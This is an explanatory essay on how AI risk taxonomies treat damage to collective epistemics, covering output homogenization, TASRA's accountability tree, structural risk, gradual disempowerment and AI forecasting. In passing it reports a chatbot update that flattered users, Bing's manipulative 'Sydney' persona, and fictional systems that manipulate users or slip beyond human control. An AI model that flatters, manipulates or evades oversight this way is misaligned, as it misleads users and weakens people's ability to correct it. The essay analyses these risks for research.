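# Collective epistemics and societal-scale harms in taxonomies of AI risk

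## What AI risk taxonomies do, and what collective epistemics means

A taxonomy of AI risk sorts the harms that artificial intelligence could cause into categories. Some categories cover harm to one person, such as a patient who gets bad medical advice. Others cover societal-scale harm, which is harm to a whole society or its institutions, or to so many individuals that it amounts to harm to society. Collective epistemics refers to how well a society forms accurate beliefs, corrects errors and reasons together, so damage to it is a societal-scale harm. Several taxonomies include such damage. Technical research on AI safety, which mostly starts from engineering problems in particular systems, has addressed it less.

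Part of the difficulty is that this harm can build up even when every single conversation goes fine. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 604 of the 750 answers (80.5%) compared time to a river. At that rate, if thirty pupils each asked a chatbot for a metaphor about time, about 24 would get a river. A teacher reading all thirty would notice the repetition, but each pupil would see only one reasonable answer.

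Forecasts, unlike metaphors, can be wrong, so they can show whether models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which three different companies built, on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes later became known. The error on each question is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Between any two of the models, these errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A second chatbot used to check the first therefore tends to be wrong on the same questions.

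Under a standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters. A market in which ten copies bet against each other got 67.6% of questions right, plus or minus five percentage points, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone.

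Some of this agreement is to be expected even from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often one expects independent models to agree, and two models that both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will often agree without any common cause. The same objection applies to the forecasting figures, since an unlikely event that does happen will make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The metaphor results have a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues scored the similarity of answers on a scale where 0.8 counted as convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also pass that mark because they answer the same prompt. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so this explains only part of the effect. But no one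 in this dispute collected answers from people, who might also have written about rivers.

### Sorting harms and choosing problems

A taxonomy can easily include a diffuse harm, one that consists of many small effects, often from many systems and actors, with no single event or culprit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, has a category called "epistemic erosion" for cases where no single use of AI undermines shared knowledge but the combined effect does. The AI Risk Repository, which MIT Sloan describes as a living database, holds more than 1,700 risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" among the categories they assessed. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 taxonomy sorts society-wide harms by who is accountable for them rather than by subject matter.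 Under any of these schemes, a harm can be included if it is plausible and different from related entries, even if nobody knows what to do about it.

A research agenda lists problems that a field proposes to work on, so each entry has to be something a researcher could start on. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) chose four problems they called "ready for research" and gave directions for the next few years. Robustness research aims to build models that keep working under attack and in unusual situations. Monitoring research aims to detect malicious use, track a model's predictions and discover unexpected abilities. Alignment research aims to build models that represent and safely pursue human values, including those that are hard to write down. Systemic safety research addresses hazards in the setting where people use and govern AI. A more recent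 agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), covers risk assessment first and then building trustworthy systems, though it also gives societal resilience a dedicated focus.

A harm can drop out between the list of dangers and the list of problems, and sometimes the drop happens inside one document. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI as capable as skilled people. They name four areas of risk:

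| Risk area | What it covers | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to do harm | Yes |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm its developer didn't intend | Yes |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing it | No: ordinary safety engineering should make severe cases much less likely |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | No: each risk often needs its own approach, and many need new norms or institutions |

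The pupils and their rivers would be a structural risk, if a very mild one, and the plan would also exclude them because it covers only severe harm. Leaving out structural risks is reasonable enough for an AI company, which can change its own model but can't do much about society's norms. Shah and colleagues add that their technical work still helps, because a government can only demand that models meet some vague standard if developers know how to train a model to meet it. But they leave out mistakes because they expect familiar methods to work, and structural risks because a developer would find it hard to address them. We can therefore infer little about how serious researchers think a harm is from its absence from their agenda.

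Chatbot training also focuses on one answer at a time. Developers first train a language model to continue enormous amounts of text. Then they show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They commonly use many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. They choose the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is as close as possible to 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty preserves some variety, but the reward model gives "time is a river" the same score whether one pupil gets that answer or a million do.

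It also matters whose taste the score reflects. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent human judgments for each item they tested, and found that reward models matched people's ratings less well when answers were of similar quality but people disagreed about them. They attribute this to training that tends to assume everyone shares one notion of quality. That is a plausible reason for chatbots to converge, but the ratings can't be the whole explanation, because models from different companies also learn from much the same public internet.

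### What collective epistemics means

Philosophers in the tradition of Descartes mostly asked how an individual, thinking alone, could come to know things. Social epistemology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, asks how people can best pursue the truth with the help of other people and institutions, or in spite of them, and how groups pursue it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone relies on the word of scientists, journalists and other experts. Much of what a society knows therefore depends on who checks whose claims.

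*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes the reasons that justify a belief as spread across a community. Most people who believe that a bridge is safe couldn't say why, but an engineer could, and another engineer could catch the first one's error. Hila worries that chatbots may do damage even if their answers are reliable, because people who can always get the right answer have less cause to learn the reasons behind it, and over time fewer people are left who could notice a wrong one. This is a philosophical argument, and only observation can settle whether people do stop learning the reasons.

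Collective epistemics differs from individual knowledge, and also from misinformation and disinformation, which often take its place in public debate about AI. Misinformation is false content, and disinformation is false content that someone spreads on purpose. Collective epistemics describes the society that receives such content. A town with a good newspaper and a habit of checking claims may take in a lot of false content without much damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the quantity of synthetic content is not a sufficient measure of harm, and that an assessment should look at how well people can still coordinate and respond to a crisis.

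True content can also do damage. If every popular chatbot gave the same three accurate causes for a recession and left out a fourth, a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. The omission would still matter if, as *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues, the knowledge people can easily reach shapes what they care about and therefore what politicians take up. The paper also grants that similar outputs are not a problem in themselves but become one when they narrow the range of information available to people. The experts' category of "pollution of information ecosystem" would probably miss the recession case, because its description starts from AI-generated misinformation.

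Two imaginary societies help to test the definition. In the uniform society, everyone answers the same nine questions in ten correctly and gets the tenth wrong. In the quarrelsome society, each person answers only seven in ten correctly, but people get different questions wrong and argue about them. Individual members of the uniform society know more, but they never meet anyone with a different answer to the tenth question. They therefore have no reason to reconsider it, and the error can last indefinitely.

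Members of the quarrelsome society constantly disagree. If they simply vote and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 people will be right about 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 more than 99.99% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, the jury theorem, in 1785. It depends heavily on independence, though. The formula for forecasters implies that if people's errors correlate at even 0.2, an enormous population is no more accurate than about five independent people, whose majority is right only about 84% of the time, and the uniform society is ahead again.

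The definition therefore doesn't yield a single ranking of the two. The uniform society is better at forming accurate beliefs but very bad at correcting errors, and how much the quarrelsome society gains from its arguments depends on how much its members' errors differ. The comparison does rule out judging a society by the average accuracy of its members. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed a related result formally in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes it, a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each person who uses it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would, because everyone who shares the rule fails together.

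### Epistemic risk and its three mechanisms

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) defines epistemic risks as those that advances in AI pose to humanity's shared ability to arrive at accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its "information environment" healthy. It traces these risks to three main mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. Because cognitive offloading affects individuals first, it makes sense for "epistemic risk" to cover damage to a person's abilities as well as a society's.

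Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication. Manipulation does this by bypassing or exploiting the person's reasoning. Yang and colleagues cover deliberate misuse, such as manipulating politics, radicalizing people or escalating conflicts. They also include unintended harms, such as sycophancy and risks to users' mental health. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

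Cognitive offloading means using a tool to do a mental task instead of doing it oneself. People have long done this with calculators and address books, but Yang and colleagues argue that AI makes it possible in a qualitatively different way, with a risk of cognitive decline. One possible difference is that people can now offload beliefs themselves. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the term "belief offloading" for cases where someone accepts a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. For example, someone might take a chatbot's word on which store to shop at, which is harmless if it affects only that decision. Offloading a belief is more serious when many other beliefs depend on it. It also matters whether the system offers reasons and comparisons that the person then works through or only supplies a conclusion.

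AI systems and the people who use them can form a feedback loop. People ask the systems for text, ideas and advice, and use some of the results in what they write and do. Developers train later models on the record of that activity, and those models advise people from a stock of material that may have become narrower. Researchers have already identified a purely technical version called model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose information about the original data. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) extends the loop to human decisions and raises the possibility that no AI-free record of human behavior will remain for comparison.

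Yang and colleagues hold that such loops already drive homogenization, a narrowing of the range of ideas, arguments or errors in a population. The evidence that *Doom Researching* (2026) collects is more modest than that claim. A meta-analysis of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer found that AI use had a statistically significant but small homogenizing effect, which was stronger in tightly constrained tasks than in open-ended ones. Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop itself in records of real GPT use and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new versions. But diversity rose in some periods, and they claim only partial support.

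Yang and colleagues also think the loops may lead to fragmentation, which seems to be the opposite of homogenization. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an extreme form, in which society breaks up into countless bubbles of one person and one AI, each with its own criteria for what counts as true. Both predictions could be right if people came to share phrases and arguments while their chatbots confirmed each of them in a different opinion. Researchers would then find homogenization or fragmentation depending on whether they measured only the variety of wording or only agreement about facts.

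Yang and colleagues think the mechanisms probably strengthen one another. For example, someone who has stopped checking answers is easier to persuade, and what they then write may end up in the next model's training data. Yang and colleagues also believe that AI could improve collective epistemics more than any earlier tool, but that it won't do so by default. They outline remedies ranging from AI system design to institutional reform.

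## Classifying societal harms by who is accountable

AI could damage a society's reasoning through persuasion, cognitive offloading and feedback loops, but a list of these mechanisms doesn't show who is responsible for preventing the damage. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies societal-scale harms by whose actions lead to them, whether those people form a unified group, and whether they act deliberately. Most earlier papers on such harms dealt with a single advanced system pursuing the wrong goals. Critch and Russell point out that misinformation and election interference can also result from several systems interacting, or from people misusing a system that works as designed.

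Their taxonomy is a decision tree with five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology:

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is one unified group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating it? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Go to 2 |
| 2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Go to 3 |
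| 3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Go to 4 |
| 4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4: willful indifference | Go to 5 |
| 5. Do they act mainly for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization | Type 6: state weaponization |

The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real case of diffuse responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, and no single company was responsible. Critch and Russell illustrate willful indifference with an invented company that learns from automated testing that it can gain users by getting them to create problems for each other that only its own tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the strategy is profitable and the company continues it.

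The method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers have used since the early 1960s. An engineer starts with the failure to be avoided, splits it by some condition, such as whether a given part is working, and then splits each branch again. If the answers at every fork cover all the possibilities, the ends of the branches do too. Any harm that AI does to a society must therefore fall into one of the six types. Diffusion of responsibility also covers cases where many systems with different objectives are involved and "what the creators intended" has no clear meaning.

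The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and states that these categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Critch, by contrast, wrote in his 2023 announcement of *TASRA* that he hoped the paper would make a good case for using logically exhaustive arguments to find risks. But an exhaustive scheme can still be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

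Two people may also classify the same harm differently, because "primarily accountable", "major impact" and "substantial risk" are matters of degree, and they must still assign borderline cases to a category.

### Stories about advice, trust and control

Critch and Russell illustrate the types with short fictional stories, several of them about reasoning and trust. In "The Indulging Advice Bot", developers test a chatbot for people under stress. After six months, users report large benefits and almost no regrets. The developers release a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often tells them to get some distance from the source of their stress. When a whole group of friends hears this, quitting a job or leaving college starts to look normal, and many groups do it together. The trial could not have revealed this because the developers never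 recruited groups of friends.

This is a "bigger than expected" harm, and the proposed remedies are aimed at developers. Professional standards should push developers to predict such outcomes. Systems should be able to estimate their own impact, avoid large effects outside their intended area, and act more cautiously when many copies are running. Critch and Russell acknowledge that measures of impact were still preliminary and that no one had applied them to language systems.

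In "The Cynical Email Helper", a company with over a billion users offers suggested replies, with a private explanation of why each reply is a good idea. The helper learns from how often people send its suggestions, and people send more when the explanation makes them nervous about offending someone. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious, secretive and easily offended. "The Corrupt Mediator" repeats the pattern with governments, which use a tool to negotiate treaties. The tool learns to settle small disputes in ways that please the staff involved, while the agreements become so complicated that the governments can't manage them without the tool. Trade declines and wars become more frequent.

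In both stories, the developers measured use and assumed it meant benefit. Critch and Russell's partial remedy is the assistance game, in which an AI system tries to serve a person's preferences without complete information about them, and learns more from what the person does. Deceiving the person is then a poor strategy because it makes the system's information less reliable. But the game doesn't settle what should happen when the technology changes the person's preferences. It also has only two players, so it leaves out people who never installed the email helper but are harmed by it, such as a friend who gets a guarded reply to a party invitation. Critch and Russell therefore think that a plan for benefiting society needs at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and some representation of everyone else.

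"The Production Web", the longest story, is about diffuse responsibility. Competing firms sell software that first helps managers and then replaces them. Companies that keep human workers can't match the prices of those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until together they can mine, build and ship without human input. Life improves for years, but then the companies begin to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then, people depend on them too much to shut them down.

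This story is mainly about economics, but it depends on a failure of collective epistemics. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and even board members can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Critch and Russell compare the situation to lead in food, which can slowly damage people's mental health in amounts too small to notice in any single meal. Regulators solved that problem by testing food. Critch and Russell call for similar regulation of algorithms, an institution that monitors how algorithms interact worldwide, and a new technical discipline to support both.

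### Three epistemic harms in the tree

If a government agency builds a language model and uses it to turn a rival country's citizens against each other, the answer to all five questions is yes, so the harm is state weaponization. If the agency uses a private company's chatbot instead, the questions apply to the company, because it created the chatbot, and the company didn't intend any harm. Read literally, the tree then classifies the campaign as "worse than expected" or as willful indifference, depending on whether the company foresaw such campaigns. Critch and Russell can't have meant this, because they describe state weaponization as AI that states deploy, and one of their examples of criminal weaponization is delivery-drone software that someone repurposes to carry explosives. Someone who rewrites drone software might count as one of its creators, but it's hard to say the same of a chatbot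 user.

Next, suppose that one company updates its chatbot and the new version flatters people. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o, as Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) recount in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*. In the tree, the type of such a harm depends on what the company was thinking:

- If it saw the update as a small change of tone that would hardly affect society, the harm is bigger than expected.
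- If it expected a large effect and thought it would be good, the harm is worse than expected.
- If it knew of the danger and released the update anyway because flattered users come back, the harm is willful indifference.

Users get the same flattery in each case. The type can also change as knowledge spreads, since a company that released a similar update today could hardly claim it expected no risk.

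Finally, suppose that people who use a dozen companies' products gradually get worse at constructing arguments. This is diffusion of responsibility, since no one group made all the products. But if we consider only one company's product and its share of the damage, the answer to the first question becomes yes, and we again have to ask what that company expected. The classification therefore depends on how much technology we consider at once, which the tree doesn't specify.

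Epistemic harm is scattered across nearly every type in this taxonomy. This is inconvenient for researchers, because no field corresponds to "worse than expected", and a team that studies flattery can't divide its work by what companies knew or intended. The division is useful, however, for deciding who should act. A company that misjudged its update needs better tests, whereas one that knew about the problem needs an outside auditor or a regulator, since a technical fix does little good if the company doesn't want to use it. Neither remedy will work on a state that runs influence campaigns, and Critch and Russell suggest working on its incentives, for example with AI tools that help countries negotiate.

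The tree is least helpful for the slow loss of reasoning skill. Its remedies for diffuse responsibility include a global oversight institution that doesn't exist and a discipline that would combine control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory.

Sorting harms by what the creators expected is also too lenient on careless companies. A commenter on the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the finer distinctions that lawyers make: intent, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence and accident. Negligence means that someone should have known about a risk. In the tree, a company that never tested for flattery falls under "worse than expected", together with one that tested carefully and was unlucky.

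### Many hands and structural risk

It was hard to blame anyone for a collective result long before chatbots existed. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) still holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did so neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse if it was deliberate or negligent.

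He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If it worked for one person, it would work for each of the others, and no one would be responsible for anything that several people were willing to do. An AI company makes this excuse if it keeps its chatbot flattering because competitors would otherwise win its users.

Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly helps with the third example. It may be impossible to say who is to blame for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to find out who skipped the usual precautions at the well. Similarly, no single person causes a nation to reason worse, but a manager may have decided not to check whether a homework feature leaves pupils less able to do the homework.

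Even so, some harm remains unaccounted for, because the damage can exceed what individuals did wrong. For this remainder, Thompson proposes what he calls prospective design responsibility, in which an organization appoints named overseers to look for flaws in its structure and change it or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. The overseers need to be independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information comes from insiders. Critch and Russell's global institution would face the same difficulty, since AI companies would know far more about their systems than it would.

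*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies the problem of many hands to machine learning, where many people work on a model, from the first formulation of its task to the monitoring of the finished system. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that responsibility can also spread between the companies that supply a system and those that use it, and through the systems themselves when models train other models or AI agents start further agents. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a separate problem from the philosophical literature, the responsibility gap, in which no human can be held responsible because nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do. This gap could arise even if a single developer built the machine.

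Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, shift attention from blame to incentives. They object to the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents because both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a person did something bad or a machine malfunctioned. A structural perspective assumes that changing one person's behavior would often leave the risk about the same. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

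Their main example is a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they worried that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore want social scientists and historians to join the discussion, and argue for shared norms where no company or country can fix a problem alone.

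Critch and Russell cite this work in support of their first type, but the two ideas only partly overlap. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* explains that structure is meant as a perspective one can take on any risk, including misuse and accidents, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. Competition may be the main reason a company releases a flattering chatbot, but the tree would classify the harm only by what the company expected. The same point counts against Google DeepMind's safety plan, which sets structural risks aside as a separate area. A developer that does this can still face structural pressures in its own decisions about misuse and misalignment.

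### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system or person planning it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and fairly content. If AI does the work instead, that reason weakens. Anyone who refuses to hand tasks to AI loses out to competitors who do, so each handover can be sensible for whoever makes it.

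Kulveit and colleagues note that the Production Web matches their scenario. Their main addition on collective epistemics is an account of culture, in which they include beliefs. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that badly harmed its believers tended to disappear along with their communities. AI systems that can create, select and pass on ideas would weaken this limit, and could also produce persuasive but harmful ideas faster than a society could learn to resist them.

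Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, and these posts became training data for later models. Models from other companies now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. As Kulveit and colleagues say, the actual harm has been small. Sydney is also far from being an ideology that no longer needs human believers.

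Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason to doubt regulatory remedies like Critch and Russell's. If a state protects its citizens from manipulative AI by controlling what circulates, it gains unprecedented power over how they understand the world. The public then has to keep the state in check using the same judgment the state is supposed to protect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limiting AI, strengthening democratic processes, and taking measurements such as the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by people rather than AI, but they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

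This argument is about the future, and parts of it are open to challenge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because a society whose institutions were failing might also struggle to build chips and power stations. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes the argument more precise by giving its central loop a mathematical form for an AI that only offers advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a smaller, temporary version in real chatbot conversations. It treats deferring to a chatbot as harmful only if it leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that aren't really their own.

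### Risks to democratic and social systems

Two versions of one paper, from a group led by Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto, sort harms by the part of government they damage. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* is dated 23 February 2026, and *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, is dated 25 March 2026. They have the same lead author, open with the same faked phone calls in President Biden's voice, and share many sentences. The February author list includes the note "additional senior authors welcome", and Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others had joined by March. According to a footnote in the March version, most authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

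The paper treats government as a loop. Institutions take in demands and information from the public, process them, and report their decisions back in a form that people can challenge. The February version lists six ways in which AI could break this loop, and the March version adds the concentration of power:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Would better-aligned models help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Public debate draws on fewer ways of framing an issue | Partly; current alignment methods help to cause it |
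| Belief reinforcement | Personalized chatbots harden the views that users already hold | Partly; current alignment methods help to cause it |
| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more plausible submissions than they can read | No |
| Epistemic flood | Producing content becomes much cheaper than checking it | Little |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision came about | Partly |
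| Normative centralization | Governments import a developer's values along with its model | Partly; the model behaves as its developer intended |
| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens and more on AI providers | No |

The last column is the main change between the versions. In February, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues assumed that AI systems already have the right intentions and values, and argued that the risks would remain. In March, they gave alignment a larger role, as both a partial remedy and a partial cause. This makes their taxonomy more useful to technical researchers than Critch and Russell's, because it shows where changing a model could help. It is also less complete, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues chose seven representative failures and don't claim to cover everything.

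Their example of a public consultation shows why the answer is sometimes no. Officials have long taken a fluent, well-organized letter as a rough sign that the writer knows and cares about the issue. Once everyone uses AI to write letters, officials can no longer infer this from the writing, even if every letter is honest and comes from a real citizen. No letter-writer has done anything wrong, and a better-behaved chatbot wouldn't fix the problem because it would still write good letters.

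The paper also reports how Taiwan dealt with a scattered harm by making platforms accountable for it. In 2024, fake advertisements impersonating public figures spread across social media there. The government brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and their proposals included making platforms liable for unsolicited deepfakes. A law followed, and impersonation ads fell by 94% within a year, though with no comparison country, it is hard to say how much of the drop was due to the law. As in Thompson's approach, the platforms became responsible for preventing the harm, regardless of who had made the ads. But people can identify and count fake advertisements. Before making AI companies liable for a decline in reasoning, a government would need a way to measure the decline and work out how much each product had contributed.

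## Better human judgment as a safety problem in the 2021 research agenda

Most remedies for diffuse harm depend on governments and companies making sensible decisions. In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues treat bad decisions by these institutions as a safety problem that machine learning researchers could work on. They propose AI systems that forecast events for political leaders and point out what the leaders have overlooked.

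This proposal is part of systemic safety. Hendrycks and colleagues relate systemic safety to robustness, monitoring and alignment using an idea from risk analysis, that a risk depends on a hazard and on people's exposure and vulnerability to it. For example, a wet floor is a hazard, a warning sign reduces people's exposure to it, and young adults are less vulnerable to a fall than the elderly. Monitoring reduces exposure to AI hazards, robustness makes systems less vulnerable, and alignment makes the systems less hazardous. Systemic safety changes the surroundings, like a fan that dries the floor.

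A system's surroundings matter because it can work as designed and still be dangerous. Nuclear weapons were a reliable technology during the Cold War, but misunderstandings and political turmoil brought the world close to catastrophe several times. Hendrycks and colleagues expect future crises to be similarly risky as militaries adopt AI. They call their approach speculative and say that policy work will also be necessary.

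The comparison with nuclear weapons shows that reliable technology isn't enough, but not that forecasts would help. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American planners didn't know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. A forecasting system working from the same intelligence would have lacked this information too, although a good adviser might have asked about such weapons.

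The agenda includes forecasting and advisory systems under the heading "Improved Epistemics and Decision Making". A forecasting system would estimate the probability of events such as a war or an epidemic in the next few months or years. It could read more sources than a person, work faster and avoid taking political sides. An advisory system would suggest questions to ask, similar past cases, and options with their trade-offs.

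Forecasters aim for calibration, which means that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. But calibration alone isn't much use to a leader. If a forecaster gives each of ten border disputes a 10% chance of becoming a war and one of them does, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped the leader tell which dispute it would be.

Hendrycks and colleagues also caution that leaders might rely too much on an accurate tool, and that presenting its forecasts carelessly might encourage them to take risks. For example, a president who hears there is a 95% chance that a rival will back down may push harder than one who has no estimate, even if the other 5% is the chance of nuclear war.

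### Tools for leaders rather than the public

The intended users are political leaders and military command centers. The agenda doesn't propose any research on whether AI weakens the public's reasoning, though it touches on the subject in several places. Hendrycks and colleagues want models to express their uncertainty so that their overseers don't defer to them too much. They mention platforms that addicted users by maximizing clicks, but describe the damage as a loss of wellbeing. They also ask how to act "if many humans spend most of their time chatting with compelling bots", but they treat this as an ethical question that AI systems might one day help to answer, and don't suggest studying how this affects people.

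The agenda's definition of one category of risk covers the ability of "global society", as well as of institutions, to operate in an informed and prudent way. This is close to collective epistemics, but the agenda's proposals for improving judgment cover only institutions.

A country's cabinet could therefore have excellent forecasts while its citizens got worse at weighing evidence. The citizens would then find it harder to tell whether the cabinet was using the forecasts well.

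### How AI forecasting improved

Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, soon helped build a test for AI forecasting. In *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) collected 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news sorted by date. A model could look up only articles published before a question closed. On true-or-false questions, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the combined forecasts of the human participants and 50% for guessing.

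Those results are now history. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores, where zero would be a tie and a negative number means that the professionals won:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
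| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots were statistically tied. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. The best people still had a slight edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the ten best. This may be partly because forecasters who make the same mistakes add little to one another, but many of the bots may also have been bad forecasters.

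People and bots also compete on a single leaderboard in the Metaculus Cup. On August 20, 2026, a bot led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he now thinks they are close. He has been working with an AI forecasting company.

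On another test, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by such people, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. It also cites the large margins by which Metaculus' professionals used to beat AI, but those had vanished by 2026. The objection about markets is more serious, because a leader can look up a market price without any AI.

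### From better forecasts to safer AI

AI now matches top human forecasters on standard questions. To get from there to safer AI, the argument needs several premises:

1. AI gives leaders better forecasts than they already have, including on the questions they face in a crisis.
2. Leaders pay attention to the forecasts and give them the right weight.
3. Leaders who understand the likely consequences choose more carefully.
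4. Their choices make a difference to how safely people build and use AI.
5. The research doesn't add more danger than it removes, for instance by speeding up AI in general or helping reckless rivals.

Forecasters in tournaments mostly predict whether something will happen, but leaders need to know what will happen if they act. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. They can mislead even when they are accurate. For example, a safety rule might halve the risk of a serious AI accident, from 20% to 10% in alarming times and from 2% to 1% in calm ones. If the two kinds of times are equally common, and governments impose the rule 90% of the time when things are alarming but only 10% of the time when they are calm, accidents will follow in 9.1% of cases with the rule and 3.8% of cases without it. Accurate forecasts would then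 make a good rule look dangerous, because governments mostly impose it when the risk is already high.

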